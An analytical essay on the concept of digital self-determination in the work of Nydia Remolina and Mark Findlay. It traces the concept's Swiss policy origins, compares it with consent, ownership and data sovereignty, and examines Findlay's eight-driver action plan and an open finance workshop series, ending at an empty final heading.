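# Digital self-determination in the work of Nydia Remolina and Mark Findlay

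## The authors, the project and its publications

Digital self-determination (DSD) is the idea that people and their communities should take an informed part in decisions about how others access, manage and use their data. Companies and public bodies now mostly make these decisions alone.

Two legal scholars, Nydia Remolina and Mark Findlay, developed a theoretical framework for digital self-determination at Singapore Management University (SMU) in 2021. In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination* (2021), they started from older theories of self-determination and asked how a digital society changes them. Switzerland's foreign ministry paid for the work. Findlay wrote most of the Singapore group's later publications, alone or with other colleagues.

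### The two authors

Remolina studies financial regulation and also works on AI governance. According to her Singapore Management University (SMU) staff page, *Nydia REMOLINA LEON*, she has been an assistant professor of law there since January 2022 and deputy director of its Centre for Commercial Law in Asia since July 2025. From 2017 to 2021 she advised the Colombian bank Bancolombia on digital transformation and policy, and from 2019 to 2021 she was also a research associate at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance, where the DSD project took place. Her doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, still in progress in January 2026, is about systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads to the rest.

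Findlay directed that centre when the project began. His background is in criminal justice. He was a law professor at the University of Sydney for 25 years, where he ran the Institute of Criminology, and then spent more than a decade at SMU. He has since left Singapore. He is a distinguished fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. According to its profile of him, *Professor Mark Findlay*, he is also an honorary professorial fellow at the University of Edinburgh's law school and a visiting professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He also teaches at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok.

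Remolina and Findlay had written together before. *Our Research*, the SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance's list of its output, has two joint papers from May 2020, both about the pandemic. One, written with Jia Yuan Loke and Benjamin Tham, is about the ethics of using mass data in surveillance and contact tracing, and the other is about regulating personal data under COVID-19 controls.

### Four older ideas about control over data

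A *data subject* is the person a piece of data is about. A bank customer is the data subject of her payment records, even though the bank stores them. Lawyers and governments already had several ways to give someone some control over such records, and writers on digital self-determination define their idea largely by contrast with those approaches.

*Consent* means that the data subject agrees to a use of her data, usually by accepting an organisation's terms. She must know about the use to consent to it. In *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, Findlay (2022) observed that people cannot withhold data if they do not know what happens to it after they release it.

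*Data ownership* treats data as property that its owner can sell, license or keep others from using, as with land or a patent. Remolina and Findlay placed this view at one end of a range of attitudes to self-determination, with shared access for the benefit of a community at the other.

*Data sovereignty* is a state's or group's claim to authority over data within its jurisdiction or about its members. For example, a law may require citizens' health records to be kept on servers inside the country. Findlay gave national security and economic advantage as the two main reasons states make this claim. "Digital sovereignty", by contrast, concerns infrastructure. At the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2021 Open Forum #12 Digital Selfdetermination* (2021), a United Nations session that Remolina joined, the term meant a state's ability to protect its infrastructure from interference by another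 country. The view put forward there was that a state without this ability could not guarantee DSD to its people.

*Informational self-determination*, the closest of the four in name, is a right in German constitutional law that came out of a dispute over the Census Act of 1983. The Act provided for much more than a head count. *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*, an English abstract from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), lists name, address, religious affiliation, education, occupation and housing among the items. People lodged constitutional complaints against the Act, and the court ruled on them in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*. It relied on the general right of personality, which German judges derive from Articles 1(1) and 2(1) of the constitution. The court held that, under modern data processing, this right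 gives individuals the authority in principle to "decide themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data".

The right holds only "in principle" because the state may restrict it where an overriding public interest requires it, but only through a constitutional statute that is clear enough for people to understand. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted the collection of the census data but demanded extra safeguards, including duties to notify people and to delete data. It rejected a plan to align the census answers, which officials were to collect for statistics, with the civil registers.

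The German right belongs to an individual, and a court enforces it. Findlay presents digital self-determination as an arrangement among the people who supply, hold and use data, and he deliberately avoids describing it in the language of rights.

### From Swiss policy to a Singapore research project

The term digital self-determination (DSD) was in use in Swiss policy before Remolina and Findlay's project in Singapore. The Swiss government adopted a "Digital Switzerland" strategy in September 2018, and its action plan led to a national network, "Digital Self-Determination", with members from the federal administration, universities, civil society and business. The network's *Promoting Digital Self-Determination* dates from June 2020, six months before the Singapore project. According to the Internet Governance Forum, the Swiss concept was initiated by two ambassadors, Roger Dubach of the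 foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law and Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications.

In its digital foreign policy strategy of November 2020, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2020) made DSD one of four fields of action, alongside digital governance, cybersecurity, and prosperity and sustainable development. A month later it commissioned a report on DSD from the SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance in Singapore. The centre's notice about the commission, *Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs*, describes the task as setting out the theoretical framework of DSD, based on existing literature and the centre's own research. The ministry had already adopted the concept, and the task did not include assessing whether data governance needed it.

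Remolina's curriculum vitae of January 2026, Singapore Management University's *Nydia Remolina*, lists the ministry's funding for two projects. The ministry paid 42,661 Singapore dollars for the theoretical work, which ran from 1 January to 30 June 2021 with Remolina and Findlay as joint principal investigators. It then paid 40,774 Singapore dollars for the "Open Finance and Digital Self-Determination Studio", which ran from 25 October 2021 to 25 May 2022. The total was 83,435 Singapore dollars, or about 62,000 US dollars at the exchange rates of the time. That is enough for a literature review and a handful of workshops, but it would have covered little of the cost of building a data-sharing system and watching customers use it.

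From March to May 2021, while the first grant was running, Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the Digital Asia Hub, an internet research organisation, ran an online "research sprint" on DSD for 25 students from 21 countries. Digital Asia Hub (2021) presented DSD as an "evolving normative concept" that might support autonomy in a world where digital technology narrows people's choices. The programme covered self-expression, civic life and health as well as personal data. The Berkman Klein Center's *Digital Self-Determination Research Sprint* lists Remolina, Findlay and Dubach as contributors, along with Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, who later wrote much about DSD.

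The sprint produced a public syllabus and a Wikipedia entry on DSD. Because the entry began inside the programme, it is weak evidence of independent interest in the idea.

The same group of institutions formed the International Network on Digital Self-Determination. Its undated launch notice, *Announcing the International Digital Self-Determination Network*, names five members: the Swiss foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law, the SMU centre, the Berkman Klein Center, The GovLab and a technology policy group at TUM. The network was active by June 2022, when an invitation on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, listed it as co-host, with the Swiss government, of a conference on DSD on 28 June. Some later accounts place its "official launch" at Davos in January 2024, but according to Dubach (2024), in *Navigating Today’s Geopolitical Landscape Through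 the Lens of Digital Sovereignty*, it was the network's website that was launched there.

Members of the network divided the practical work by sector. The Berkman Klein Center's *International Digital Self-Determination Network* mentions finance, migration and tourism, and the Harvard team took schools. SMU worked on open finance, in which customers' financial data is shared with other providers, and this became the subject of the studio. *Executive Summary for Workshop 1 of CAIDG’s Studio for Digital Self-Determination* (Zhang, 2021) describes a plan for three workshops with bankers, financial technology firms and regulators from Singapore and Switzerland. Wenxi Zhang, a research associate at the centre and the collaborator on the second grant, also wrote the summary of the next meeting, dated 30 May 2022.

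### Who wrote what

*The Paths to Digital Self-Determination* is the only text on DSD that Remolina and Findlay co-authored. It came out on 22 April 2021, less than four months into the first grant, as a 34-page research paper of the SMU centre. They have not revised the public version since. In January 2026, Remolina's CV at Singapore Management University still listed it under "Working Papers". She marks several other papers there as submitted for publication, but not this one. By then, work building on this founding text of the framework had appeared in books.

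Findlay alone wrote the two notes that brought the theory closer to a programme. He signed the first, the *12 FAQs*, on 25 February 2022 as director of the centre, and in it he described DSD as a form of self-regulation. The second, *Driving Digital Self-determination*, is an action plan for organisations that want to put the idea into practice. It is undated, but Findlay drew heavily on a Swiss government report of 30 March 2022, and the note was on the centre's publications page by the start of August. Its funding also differed, with Findlay acknowledging Singapore's National Research Foundation.

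Remolina's part in the second note is harder to determine. Findlay wrote that he devised the plan only after the experience of the open finance studio, which she had led with him, so her work contributed to it in some way. But her name is not on the note, and Findlay's use of "we" does not commit her to its recommendations.

Two books followed in 2023, both published by Edward Elgar and neither involving Remolina. In *AI and big data: Disruptive regulation*, Findlay, Seah and Wong (2023) used DSD more politically than the 2021 paper had. They argued that global technology companies have "colonised" access to data, and they looked to trust, ethics and DSD as ways to serve people marginalised by current data arrangements. Josephine Seah and Willow Wong had both written with Findlay at the SMU centre before.

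Findlay, Ong and Zhang (2023) edited the second book, *Elgar companion to regulating AI and big data in emerging economies*, a collection on regulation in the Global South. They also contributed a chapter, "Digital self-determination: an alternative paradigm for emerging economies". The contents page lists the chapter's authors in a different order, as Zhang, Li Min Ong and then Findlay, so citing it as Findlay's chapter would omit the first two names.

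Findlay wrote four short posts for the website of the International Network on Digital Self-Determination in February and March 2024. The site's credits are sometimes imprecise. Its reading list, *Resources*, attributes the 2021 paper to the SMU centre without naming either author, and a post from October 2023 announces his book with Seah and Wong as "Mark Findlay's New Book".

Remolina appears to have published nothing specifically on DSD since 2022. Her CV lists no article, chapter or blog post with the term in its title after the 2021 paper. Her talks on DSD also stop in mid-2022, after one at a United Nations trade conference in April and a presentation of the studio at the Swiss conference on 28 June. She has kept writing about financial data sharing, with an article on open finance in 2023 and another, on banks that supply their services through other companies, due in 2026. She may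 discuss DSD within those articles, which their titles alone cannot show. The International Network on Digital Self-Determination does not name her among its partners, who include Findlay, Zhang and Jason Grant Allen, a later director of the SMU centre.

The report of the December 2021 session at the Internet Governance Forum outlines Remolina's own view of digital self-determination (DSD). She told the panel that governments and regions understand privacy differently, which fragments the rules on data. She said the debate had to move beyond the data protection law of any one jurisdiction, and beyond personal data altogether, to questions of who can use and reuse data and how the outputs of AI models affect people. She valued DSD for broadening the debate in this way.

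## The concept and how it differs from consent, ownership and sovereignty

### The theories behind the 2021 paper

Self-determination ordinarily means governing one's own life. Remolina and Findlay asked whether data subjects can still "determine themselves" in a data-driven society. In their paper's abstract, they wrote that debates about access to data involve both autonomy and communal responsibility, which makes it urgent to re-imagine the "self" in digital settings. They were already looking for something wider than an individual's control over her own affairs a month before the paper came out, when the Harvard research sprint's programme for 25 March 2021 listed their talk "Beyond autonomy and agency, repositioning digital self determination".

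Remolina and Findlay drew partly on the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century Prussian thinker. Verhulst (2023), in *Operationalizing digital self-determination*, cites them for Kant's picture of people as "moral agents" who put rules above their own needs and emotions out of a sense of social duty. On this view, a self-determining person governs herself by rules that respect other people's autonomy, rather than simply getting what she wants, and she never treats people merely as means. A bank that secretly sells a customer's payment records treats her merely as a means. The customer has duties too, for example towards the friends whose names appear in her payments.

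Kant's philosophy only partly fits the later work on digital self-determination. He grounded duty in reason and held that it binds people whether or not they agree to it, but in Findlay's later notes, participants agree on many of their duties among themselves. Kant's philosophy supports the demand for mutual respect, but it does not explain why negotiation is the right way to decide what participants owe each other.

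Verhulst's survey of self-determination covers more than Kant. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead thought the self develops through dealings with others, so deciding for oneself includes taking their expectations into account. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguished automatic behaviour from behaviour that people consciously choose to reach a goal. International law applies self-determination to peoples, and two United Nations covenants of 1966 recognise their right to decide their political status freely. Verhulst likewise treats DSD as both collective and individual.

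A digital society changes the relation between a person and the records about her. Citing Remolina and Findlay, Verhulst describes data and individuals as "mutually constitutive", meaning that each helps to make the other. For example, a woman's purchases produce a record, a lender turns the record into a credit score, and the score affects whether she can borrow to start a business. Verhulst's account of the online self includes a person's virtual persona, her data, and data about her.

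This claim is stronger than the practical case for DSD requires. A false entry in a credit file can prevent someone from getting a loan without becoming part of who she is. She has reason to want a say in other people's decisions about her data simply because those decisions can change her life.

### "Digital", "self" and "determination"

In his 2022 note of frequently asked questions, Findlay defined DSD by taking its three words in turn.

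The "digital" in digital self-determination (DSD) refers to the digital spaces where it takes place. DSD is about managing data and aims for respectful relationships that benefit the people in them. This scope is narrower than that of the Harvard sprint.

"Self" refers to data subjects within their data communities, who should be able to oversee their sense of self in the digital sphere. A *data community* is the people among whom data is generated and circulates, and who therefore share an interest in it. Findlay wrote that digital self-determination is about more than individual autonomy because data is "essentially messages between people" and therefore always relational. For instance, when a patient pays her dentist by bank transfer, the record concerns both of them, and their banks need it too.

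"Determination" means informed choice together with a real opportunity to decide. A person lacks this if she reads a full privacy notice but has no alternative to accepting it, or if she could refuse but accepts a notice she has not understood. Findlay wrote that digital self-determination makes the people the data is about and their communities "the first line" in handling it.

The "first line" could mean that data subjects decide before anyone else does, or only that companies consult them first. Elsewhere in the same note, Findlay accepted that DSD "may progress no further than informing data subjects of their data's whereabouts". A bank could meet that minimum by sending its customers an accurate list of the companies that hold their records and changing nothing else. Findlay plainly hoped for more, including choices about how others manage the data, but he did not require those choices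 for something to count as DSD.

Findlay returned to data communities in *AI and big data*, his 2023 book with Seah and Wong. The third of its five chapters, "Disrupting data – digital self-determination", covers DSD and follows a chapter on trust as a form of regulation. According to the International Network on Digital Self-Determination, the chapter is about how the data individuals generate, especially on social media, creates social bonds within data communities. The network's announcement of the book calls DSD the "cornerstone" of its proposal for fairer data arrangements.

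The idea that data creates bonds extends the 2022 note, where data mainly circulates among people who already have some connection. Runners who post their times on an app may start as strangers and become a club through the data they share. But companies also group people who never meet. An advertiser may sort thousands of users into a category such as "likely to move house", and those users share an interest in how the advertiser uses it. They cannot act on that interest together if they do not know the category exists. So a data community in Findlay's sense may have no meetings, no spokesperson and no agreed list of members, and someone has to identify its members before they can take part in decisions.

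### Findlay's argument against exclusive claims

Findlay presented DSD as an alternative to treating data as something that one party controls and others must stay away from. Findlay's reasons are spread over several answers in the 2022 note. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data is relational, like messages between people, and is neither entirely personal nor entirely commercial.
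2. Exclusive claims over something that several people share lead to contests over who may use it.
3. Many data protection laws depend on the data subject to activate them, and people who do not know that someone is using their data cannot do so.
4. If data subjects take part from the start, and everyone involved owes duties of respect, companies gain more open access to data and data subjects gain a say in its use.
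5. Informed participation under mutual duties would therefore serve both sides better than exclusive claims do.

The claim that data is relational works well for chats, payments and group photographs, but less well for the heart rate a watch records while its owner sleeps. The watch's maker receives that reading, but nobody sent it as a message. The fact that data involves several people also does not rule out giving one of them an exclusive right. For example, a letter passes between two people, but copyright law has long let the writer control its publication while the recipient owns the paper.

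That example also counts against the idea that exclusive claims cause contests. People often fight over things because it is unclear who has the right to them, and a clear rule can end the fight. Findlay gave no cases or figures to show that data disputes are worse where rights are stronger. His point is more persuasive when applied to states. He observed that governments want to keep their own data at home and have open access to everyone else's, but they cannot all have both.

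Findlay's strongest point is that people must activate their rights. A customer cannot object to the sale of her spending history if she has never heard of the sale. But this is a fault in some laws, not in rights as such. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires organisations to tell people how they use their data without waiting for a request. The German court called for such a duty as early as 1983. A legislator who accepts Findlay's criticism could therefore strengthen the duty to notify and leave the rights in place.

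The claim that both sides gain is the one that most needs evidence. Findlay wrote that freer access would "more than" outweigh the costs of compliance. He compared digital self-determination (DSD) with compulsory licensing, which lets others use a patented invention, usually for a fee, without the patent holder's agreement. He said, without offering data, that such licensing enlivened and diversified the market and made up for any initial loss to patent holders. The comparison also fits poorly because a state imposes a compulsory licence, whereas he described DSD as "internal" and "consensual".

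Whether a company gains from DSD will depend on what it does with the data. A lender benefits if customers correct mistakes in their income records, because it can then judge loans better. A company that makes money by secretly selling location histories may lose most of that income once users find out. Findlay expected such companies to resist but described their loss of market benefit as "assumed". For some of them the loss would be real, and these are the companies whose behaviour DSD most needs to change.

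### Consent, ownership, sovereignty and portability

The first workshop of the open finance studio introduced DSD to bankers and regulators as a move away from debates about ownership, rights, sovereignty and consent. Zhang recorded that participants were asked to set aside their preconceptions about managing data. DSD differs more from some of these concepts than from others.

Of the three concepts, consent is the closest to DSD, since both depend on an informed choice. Under consent, an organisation sets its terms and the data subject accepts or refuses them, whereas under DSD she should help to set the terms and be able to revisit them later. Verhulst lists several faults in consent that this might remedy. Consent is usually a yes-or-no choice, rarely comes with enough information about future uses, and copes badly with reuse for a new purpose. It also addresses individuals even when an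 organisation combines their data in ways that affect a whole group. For example, a commuter may agree to let a phone company use her location to connect calls, without knowing that planners will later use the same records to decide which bus routes to cut, which would also affect neighbours who depend on the buses and did not agree to anything.

DSD still requires consent, because the parties must agree to any arrangement they negotiate. Marcucci and Verhulst therefore propose DSD as a complement to the existing models.

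Data ownership is further from digital self-determination. Findlay objects that it turns a relationship into a dispute over property, and Verhulst that it puts a price on something many people could use at once without using it up. Verhulst calls data a public good, which by definition nobody can be kept from using, but much of his article is about companies that keep others out by holding data in silos. He then concedes that data is neither purely a public nor purely a private good. That leaves the more modest objection that an owner could block uses that would do her little harm and help others a great deal.

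Data sovereignty differs from digital self-determination (DSD) in who holds the authority. A law that keeps health records inside a country may protect patients from foreign companies but still give them no say over what their own health ministry does with the records. Findlay wrote that DSD "should not be spatially or temporally bound" because it doesn't need property or sovereignty. His later action plan makes this harder to accept because it relies on the state to monitor self-regulation and step in when necessary. If a Swiss customer deals with a bank in Singapore, somebody has to decide which state has jurisdiction to do the monitoring.

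*Data portability* lets people have their data moved from one provider to another. A customer can take her transaction history to a new bank, but portability gives her no influence over what the old bank does with its copy. Findlay described DSD as similar to portability, but with more interaction between data subjects and data users, and with choices about managing data as well as moving it.

### A chat that one person wants deleted

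Suppose Ana and Ben have exchanged messages on an app for two years. Ana now wants the whole conversation deleted, and Ben wants to keep it. This is close to an ideal case for Findlay because the data is literally messages between people. The table shows how each approach would handle the dispute.

| Approach | Who decides | Result for the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each person, by accepting or refusing the app's terms | Ana can withdraw her agreement, but Ben has not withdrawn his |
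| Data ownership | The owner | If each owns the messages they wrote, Ana can remove her half |
| Data sovereignty | The state with authority over the data | It depends on which country's law applies and what that law is |
| Data portability | Each person, but only about moving data | Ben can take a copy elsewhere |
| Informational self-determination | The individual in principle, within limits set by law | A court may have to weigh Ana's interest against Ben's |
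| Digital self-determination | The participants together | Ana and Ben negotiate, and neither has priority |

In his action plan, Findlay wrote that the data subject's interests are "paramount". That helps Ana and Ben if they have a common complaint against the app company, but not in a dispute with each other, because both are data subjects. He foresaw disagreements about "whose interests should prevail" and left people to negotiate them by sharing information and compromising.

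Negotiation could work well here. Ben may only want the messages that prove Ana owes him 500 dollars, while Ana may only object to those that mention her health. They could keep the first group and delete the second. A rule that gave the whole conversation to one of them would prevent this solution.

If Ana and Ben cannot agree on whether to keep their messages, the result depends on the default. Ben already has the messages on his phone, so he wins if nothing is done. Ana would win if the app deleted conversations unless both people chose to keep them. Somebody has to choose between these defaults, and Findlay gave no principle for doing so. Digital self-determination therefore offers guidance on how Ana and Ben should deal with each other, but not on who should prevail. Most of the alternatives do not give a satisfying answer either, though a court can at least end the dispute with a binding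 decision.

### Does giving up rights hurt the weakest?

People with little power have good reason to value rights. Those who challenged the German census did not need the government's goodwill, because a court could order it to change its plans. A bank customer who can only negotiate depends on the bank's willingness to listen. The bank knows more about the data, employs lawyers and can usually do without one customer. If DSD replaced her rights with negotiation, she would have to bargain from a weak position instead of relying on a court.

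Findlay wrote that DSD could run in parallel with data protection law, and he did not call for that law's repeal. He warned, however, that "regulation shopping" between the two would cause confusion. But he also wanted laws to protect safe digital spaces and duties of respect "rather than restrict access based on claimant rights". That change would weaken the position of someone who now relies on a right to block the use of her data.

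The best reply on Findlay's behalf is that duties can protect people who would never use a right. A migrant worker who does not know which agencies hold his fingerprints will not file a complaint. In the action plan, Findlay makes those with the most power over the data mainly responsible for finding and listing everyone with an interest in it. Those who hold or use the data must also inform the people concerned and log that they have done so, so the worker does not have to start the process. If the agencies neglect these duties, the state can intervene.

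This reply is partly convincing, but it brings rights back in. Lawyers usually treat a duty owed to a person as giving that person a matching right. If the worker can enforce the agencies' duty, he effectively has a right; otherwise, he must hope that the agencies behave well or that a regulator takes an interest in his case. Verhulst points to the "well-established weaknesses of enforcement" in self-regulation, and he keeps people's rights in his own definition of DSD. The duties in Findlay's plan would be a useful addition to data protection law, but replacing that law with them would leave the least powerful people worse off whenever a stronger party refused to cooperate.

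### Jaume-Palasí's comparison with language

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decision-making, raised a different objection in a May 2018 talk, to the idea of self-determination over data itself. She was criticising informational self-determination, almost three years before Remolina and Findlay's paper. In *Self-Determination in a Networked Society*, Jaume-Palasí (2018) argued that autonomy is a person's control over her own actions, for which she can give reasons, and that it only has meaning among other people, whose wishes and rules may conflict with hers. Someone who wants to marry depends on the other person wanting it too, while a trapper alone in the Alaskan woods has nobody to come into conflict with. In her account, data is the technical side of communication, the medium in which people express their wishes to one another.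 She concluded that claiming self-determination over data confuses the will with the medium, like claiming sole control over English because one speaks it.

She concluded that what people call "my data" is really "data about me". If everyone controlled the medium, they would no longer have to balance their wishes against other people's, and society would resemble a collection of lonely trappers.

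Findlay could accept most of Jaume-Palasí's argument. He too treated data as communication and autonomy as something that exists among people. But she concludes from the shared nature of data that autonomy is not about governing data at all, while he concluded that people should govern data together. Since DSD gives nobody sole control, her comparison does not refute it. It may not refute the German right to informational self-determination either, because the 1983 judgment denied that individuals have absolute control over "their" data. The court reasoned that personal information reflects social reality and does not belong exclusively to the person it describes.

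The comparison with English also has a weakness. A language is a general system that anyone can use, whereas a data record is more like a particular sentence. Nobody can own English, but a patient can reasonably ask her doctor not to repeat what she said in the consulting room. Her request limits only what one listener may do with one statement, and people have long accepted limits of that kind.

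Her argument does apply to the parts of Findlay's work that put the data subject first. If data belongs to a relationship, there has to be a reason why one party's interests in it should be "paramount". The obvious reason is that the data subject usually has less power and more to lose than the company that holds the records. But that reason would apply just as well if data were not relational.

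## Safe data spaces and the trial in open finance

### The Swiss report and its code of conduct

A *data space* is an organised setting in which data holders and people who want to use their data exchange it under agreed rules. The Swiss government and Findlay both expect people to exercise digital self-determination (DSD) inside such spaces. The main Swiss plan for them is *Schaffung von vertrauenswürdigen Datenräumen basierend auf der digitalen Selbstbestimmung* (2022), a report to the government from two of its ministries, UVEK (environment, transport, energy and communications) and EDA (foreign affairs).

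The ministries saw that a few large companies held much of the data and had little reason to share it, while a growing part of the population distrusted any use of its data. Restricting exchange might reassure people, but would leave much of the data unused. UVEK and EDA argued that people would share more if they had more control. In a *trustworthy data space*, participants supply data by choice and keep the control they need. The ministries set out five principles for running one:

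- Transparency: people learn what will happen to their data before they release it, in language they understand, and there is some way to verify what they hear.
- Control: people decide who may use which data and can withdraw permission later. If the purpose is broad, the permission needs renewing from time to time.
- Fairness: operators collect no more than they need, divide costs and benefits fairly and stay independent of any one participant. They should also reduce existing discrimination, a point for which the ministries cited Remolina and Findlay's 2021 paper.
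- Responsibility: participants know the rules, can demand that others follow them and have a simple way to contest decisions against them.
- Efficiency: the data is accurate enough to use, and its format works across systems.

UVEK and EDA based digital self-determination on existing constitutional and human rights, and called informational self-determination especially important. Findlay did not adopt this foundation.

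The ministries recommended a voluntary code of conduct because data spaces were still new and they did not want to hold back innovation. Operators would report on their own compliance, and the government would consider other kinds of regulation if this did not work.

The Swiss Federal Council approved its *Code of Conduct for operating trustworthy data spaces based on digital self-determination* on 8 December 2023. The code contains 18 recommendations under four principles: transparency, control, fairness and effectiveness. Responsibility no longer has its own heading. None of the recommendations is specifically about complaints or the operator's independence, although the ministries had asked for both.

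The code is not legally binding, but organisations that sign it agree to publish regular reports on how they apply it. It is addressed to four roles: the body that governs the data space, intermediaries, data providers and data users. If a bank supplies a customer's records, the bank is the provider, and the customer may have no role. Data protection law still covers her, but that falls far short of making her "the first line" in decisions about her data.

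The code is still only a recommendation. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Swiss Data Ecosystem principles* lists it beside newer guidelines and a discussion paper on governance intended as a basis for future binding arrangements. A parliamentary motion of August 2022 instructed the government to prepare a framework law on reusing data, which may supplement or replace the code. According to The GovLab, Switzerland has no national template for a data space's rulebook, so those who set up a data space still have to write its detailed rules.

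### Why Findlay prefers "safe" to "trustworthy"

Findlay used the term *safe data space* for a digital setting in which participants deal openly over data and owe each other duties of respect. He considered trustworthiness only one part of safety. Reducing risk also contributes, but he gave more weight to participants carrying out their agreed duties. In his earlier FAQs, he wrote that safety is for data subjects and their communities to experience, and that everyone who uses data in the space has a duty to maintain it.

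Findlay noted that openness can damage trust at first. For example, a bank that admits to selling payment records may lose its customers' trust, even though the admission lets them protect themselves. But this example separates safety from trust, and trustworthiness is different from both. The Swiss term already allows for the possibility that customers distrust a bank that deserves their trust, or trust one that doesn't.

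The word "safe" adds a concern with how data subjects experience the space and how participants treat each other. Both are hard to check. A customer who doesn't know that her bank sells her records may feel safe, so finding out whether a data space is safe would require both asking customers and examining what the companies do with the data.

### The eight drivers in a loan application

Findlay's action plan has eight parts, which he called "drivers" after the software that controls a computer's hardware. He intended them to work together rather than one after another, and he expected participants to adapt them to their own setting. He was much more specific about some than others.

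| Driver | Who bears the duty | Record or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Mainly those with most power over the data who want it for a secondary purpose | A register of those with an interest in the data |
| Education | Those who hold, use or plan to use the data | A log of how they have informed people |
| Engagement | All participants | Agreed terms for communicating |
| Motivation | All participants | Optional simple agreements on duties and expectations |
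| Integrity | Nobody in particular | None specified |
| Accountability | Above all, those with most power over the data | Regular confirmation of compliance |
| Sustainment | Supporters of DSD | None specified |
| Conflict resolution | All participants | None specified |

Suppose Leila, a florist, wants to borrow 20,000 francs for a van. The lender asks for two years of her bank records. It also wants to use them to design new loans, which is a secondary purpose.

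For *inclusion*, the bank and the lender keep a register of everyone with an interest in the records, what each can claim and what each owes the others. The register includes Leila, the two companies and the software firm that carries the data between them. But Leila's account also shows transfers from her brother and payments to hundreds of other people and shops, and Findlay set no limit on whose interests count. A complete register could harm her privacy, because telling her brother he was on it might reveal that she had applied for a loan.

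*Education* requires the bank to tell Leila what records it holds, and the lender to tell her what it plans to do with them. Both keep a log, which can prove that the lender sent an explanation but not that Leila understood it. The log would be more useful if it also included her questions and the answers.

For *engagement*, Leila and the lender agree on practical matters. She might prefer to speak by phone with a named employee who replies within five working days. These details matter because nobody can negotiate with an automated message that does not accept replies.

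*Motivation* is about what each side offers. At a minimum, Leila should learn how the companies have used her data and will use it. In return, she might confirm that the records are accurate or agree to further uses. Both sides can put this in a short written agreement.

Findlay treated the *integrity* of both the data and the person it describes as a precondition for DSD. He expected data to become more reliable when data subjects check it. Leila has good reason to explain that her income seems to stop in March only because she changed accounts, but less reason to mention that a deposit of 9,000 francs was a gift from her mother rather than income from the shop. Her checks would mostly remove errors that hurt her application, so the lender would still have to verify the rest.

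Under *accountability*, the lender regularly confirms that it is following "the spirit of DSD". Findlay wanted more than a tick-box audit and suggested that participants could appoint a data steward to make sure the checks happen. Leila's steward could ask the lender which employees and systems had opened her records, and why.

*Sustainment* means making all this a habit. The bank would treat the next applicant the same way without waiting for a complaint. Supporters of DSD would run awareness programmes to persuade other companies and communities to adopt it.

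The last driver, *conflict resolution*, might matter once Leila has repaid the loan. She wants the lender to delete her records, and the lender wants to keep them for research. Findlay asked participants to watch for such disputes early and negotiate a compromise. For example, the lender could keep monthly totals and delete the individual payments. He did not say who should decide if they cannot agree. UVEK and EDA were more specific, suggesting internal complaints procedures, outside arbitration bodies chosen in advance and, for highly sensitive data, possibly an independent complaints office.

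### The open finance studio

Leila's loan is an example of open finance. When the ministries wrote their report, Swiss law, unlike EU law, did not require financial institutions to share customer data through standardised interfaces. Progress in Switzerland therefore depended largely on companies' willingness to take part, which made open finance a good subject for the SMU studio.

In November 2021, Zhang summarised the first of the three workshops planned for industry experts and regulators. Participants disagreed about what DSD was. One view was that it formed the economic part of informational self-determination and should not count as a fundamental or constitutional right. Another was that it meant being able to obtain and use a copy of data one had helped to create, an ability companies could also have. The Swiss ministries, the concept's main government sponsor, had paid for the studio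 in which these discussions took place. In their report, published four months later, they departed from the first view and based DSD on constitutional rights.

Participants agreed more about data portability. They considered it part of open finance and necessary to make open finance possible, but not the same thing. Some thought existing rules had already settled the main arguments about portability, and that the remaining problems were practical, such as how easily a company can meet a request.

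Participants also wanted standard data formats, so that different companies could use the same records. Some saw this mainly as a competition issue, since simple, standard information makes it easier for new firms to enter a market. They also discussed the cost of keeping data safe and the human effort it takes, but Zhang recorded no estimate.

The second workshop discussed how to put the idea into practice. Zhang (2022), in *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG’s Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, recorded a lack of awareness as one obstacle. Participants thought that people in parts of the Asia-Pacific region, such as small-business owners in Indonesia, put convenience ahead of careful risk management because they did not know the specific risks.

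Participants also doubted that consenting to terms and conditions by clicking a button showed any real understanding. Some called for more regulation of digital platforms, while others warned that tighter rules could make services less flexible and so less attractive to customers.

These observations are sensible, but most of them concern open finance in general. Banks would need common data formats and better explanations even if nobody had proposed DSD. Zhang also did not say how many people attended or who held which view, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the bankers opposed stricter rules and the regulators supported them.

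Zhang called the second workshop the "penultimate" one, but a third may never have taken place. The studio concluded with the Centre for AI & Data Governance's *Video Summary of Key Takeaways from Workshops 1 and 2* (2022), which, as its title indicates, covers only two workshops. The grant had ended five days before the date on Zhang's second summary.

The International Network on Digital Self-Determination later announced a full report on the open finance case. The proposals listed in the announcement include data stewards inside financial institutions, online portals where customers control the flow of their data, and standard formats for moving it. The announcement does not name any bank that has tried them.

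The studio was a discussion among experts, not a test with customers. Zhang's summaries mention no customers among the participants and no actual exchange of data. According to Arunachalam, a research assistant at the centre, Remolina said at the June 2022 conference in Lausanne that the data subject's perspective matters but that data subjects should not join every studio. Her example was migrants, who may not want to share information with the authorities. This is a good reason for caution with migrants, but it hardly applies to bank customers, whom companies often ask for their opinions.

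The Business Engineering Institute St. Gallen's *Bedürfnisanalyse zur Nutzung und Ausgestaltung von vertrauenswürdigen Datenräumen* (2023) examined what the Swiss population needs from trustworthy data spaces, but a study of needs cannot show whether the eight drivers would meet them. A trial could compare customers who share data through ordinary consent with customers whose bank and lender follow the drivers. Researchers could measure which group understood the arrangement better, refused more uses of their data and got better loans. Open finance has spread rapidly in several jurisdictions, according to Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues' *Opening doors to open finance* (2026), so there are now more places to run such a trial.

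### Who checks the registers and logs?

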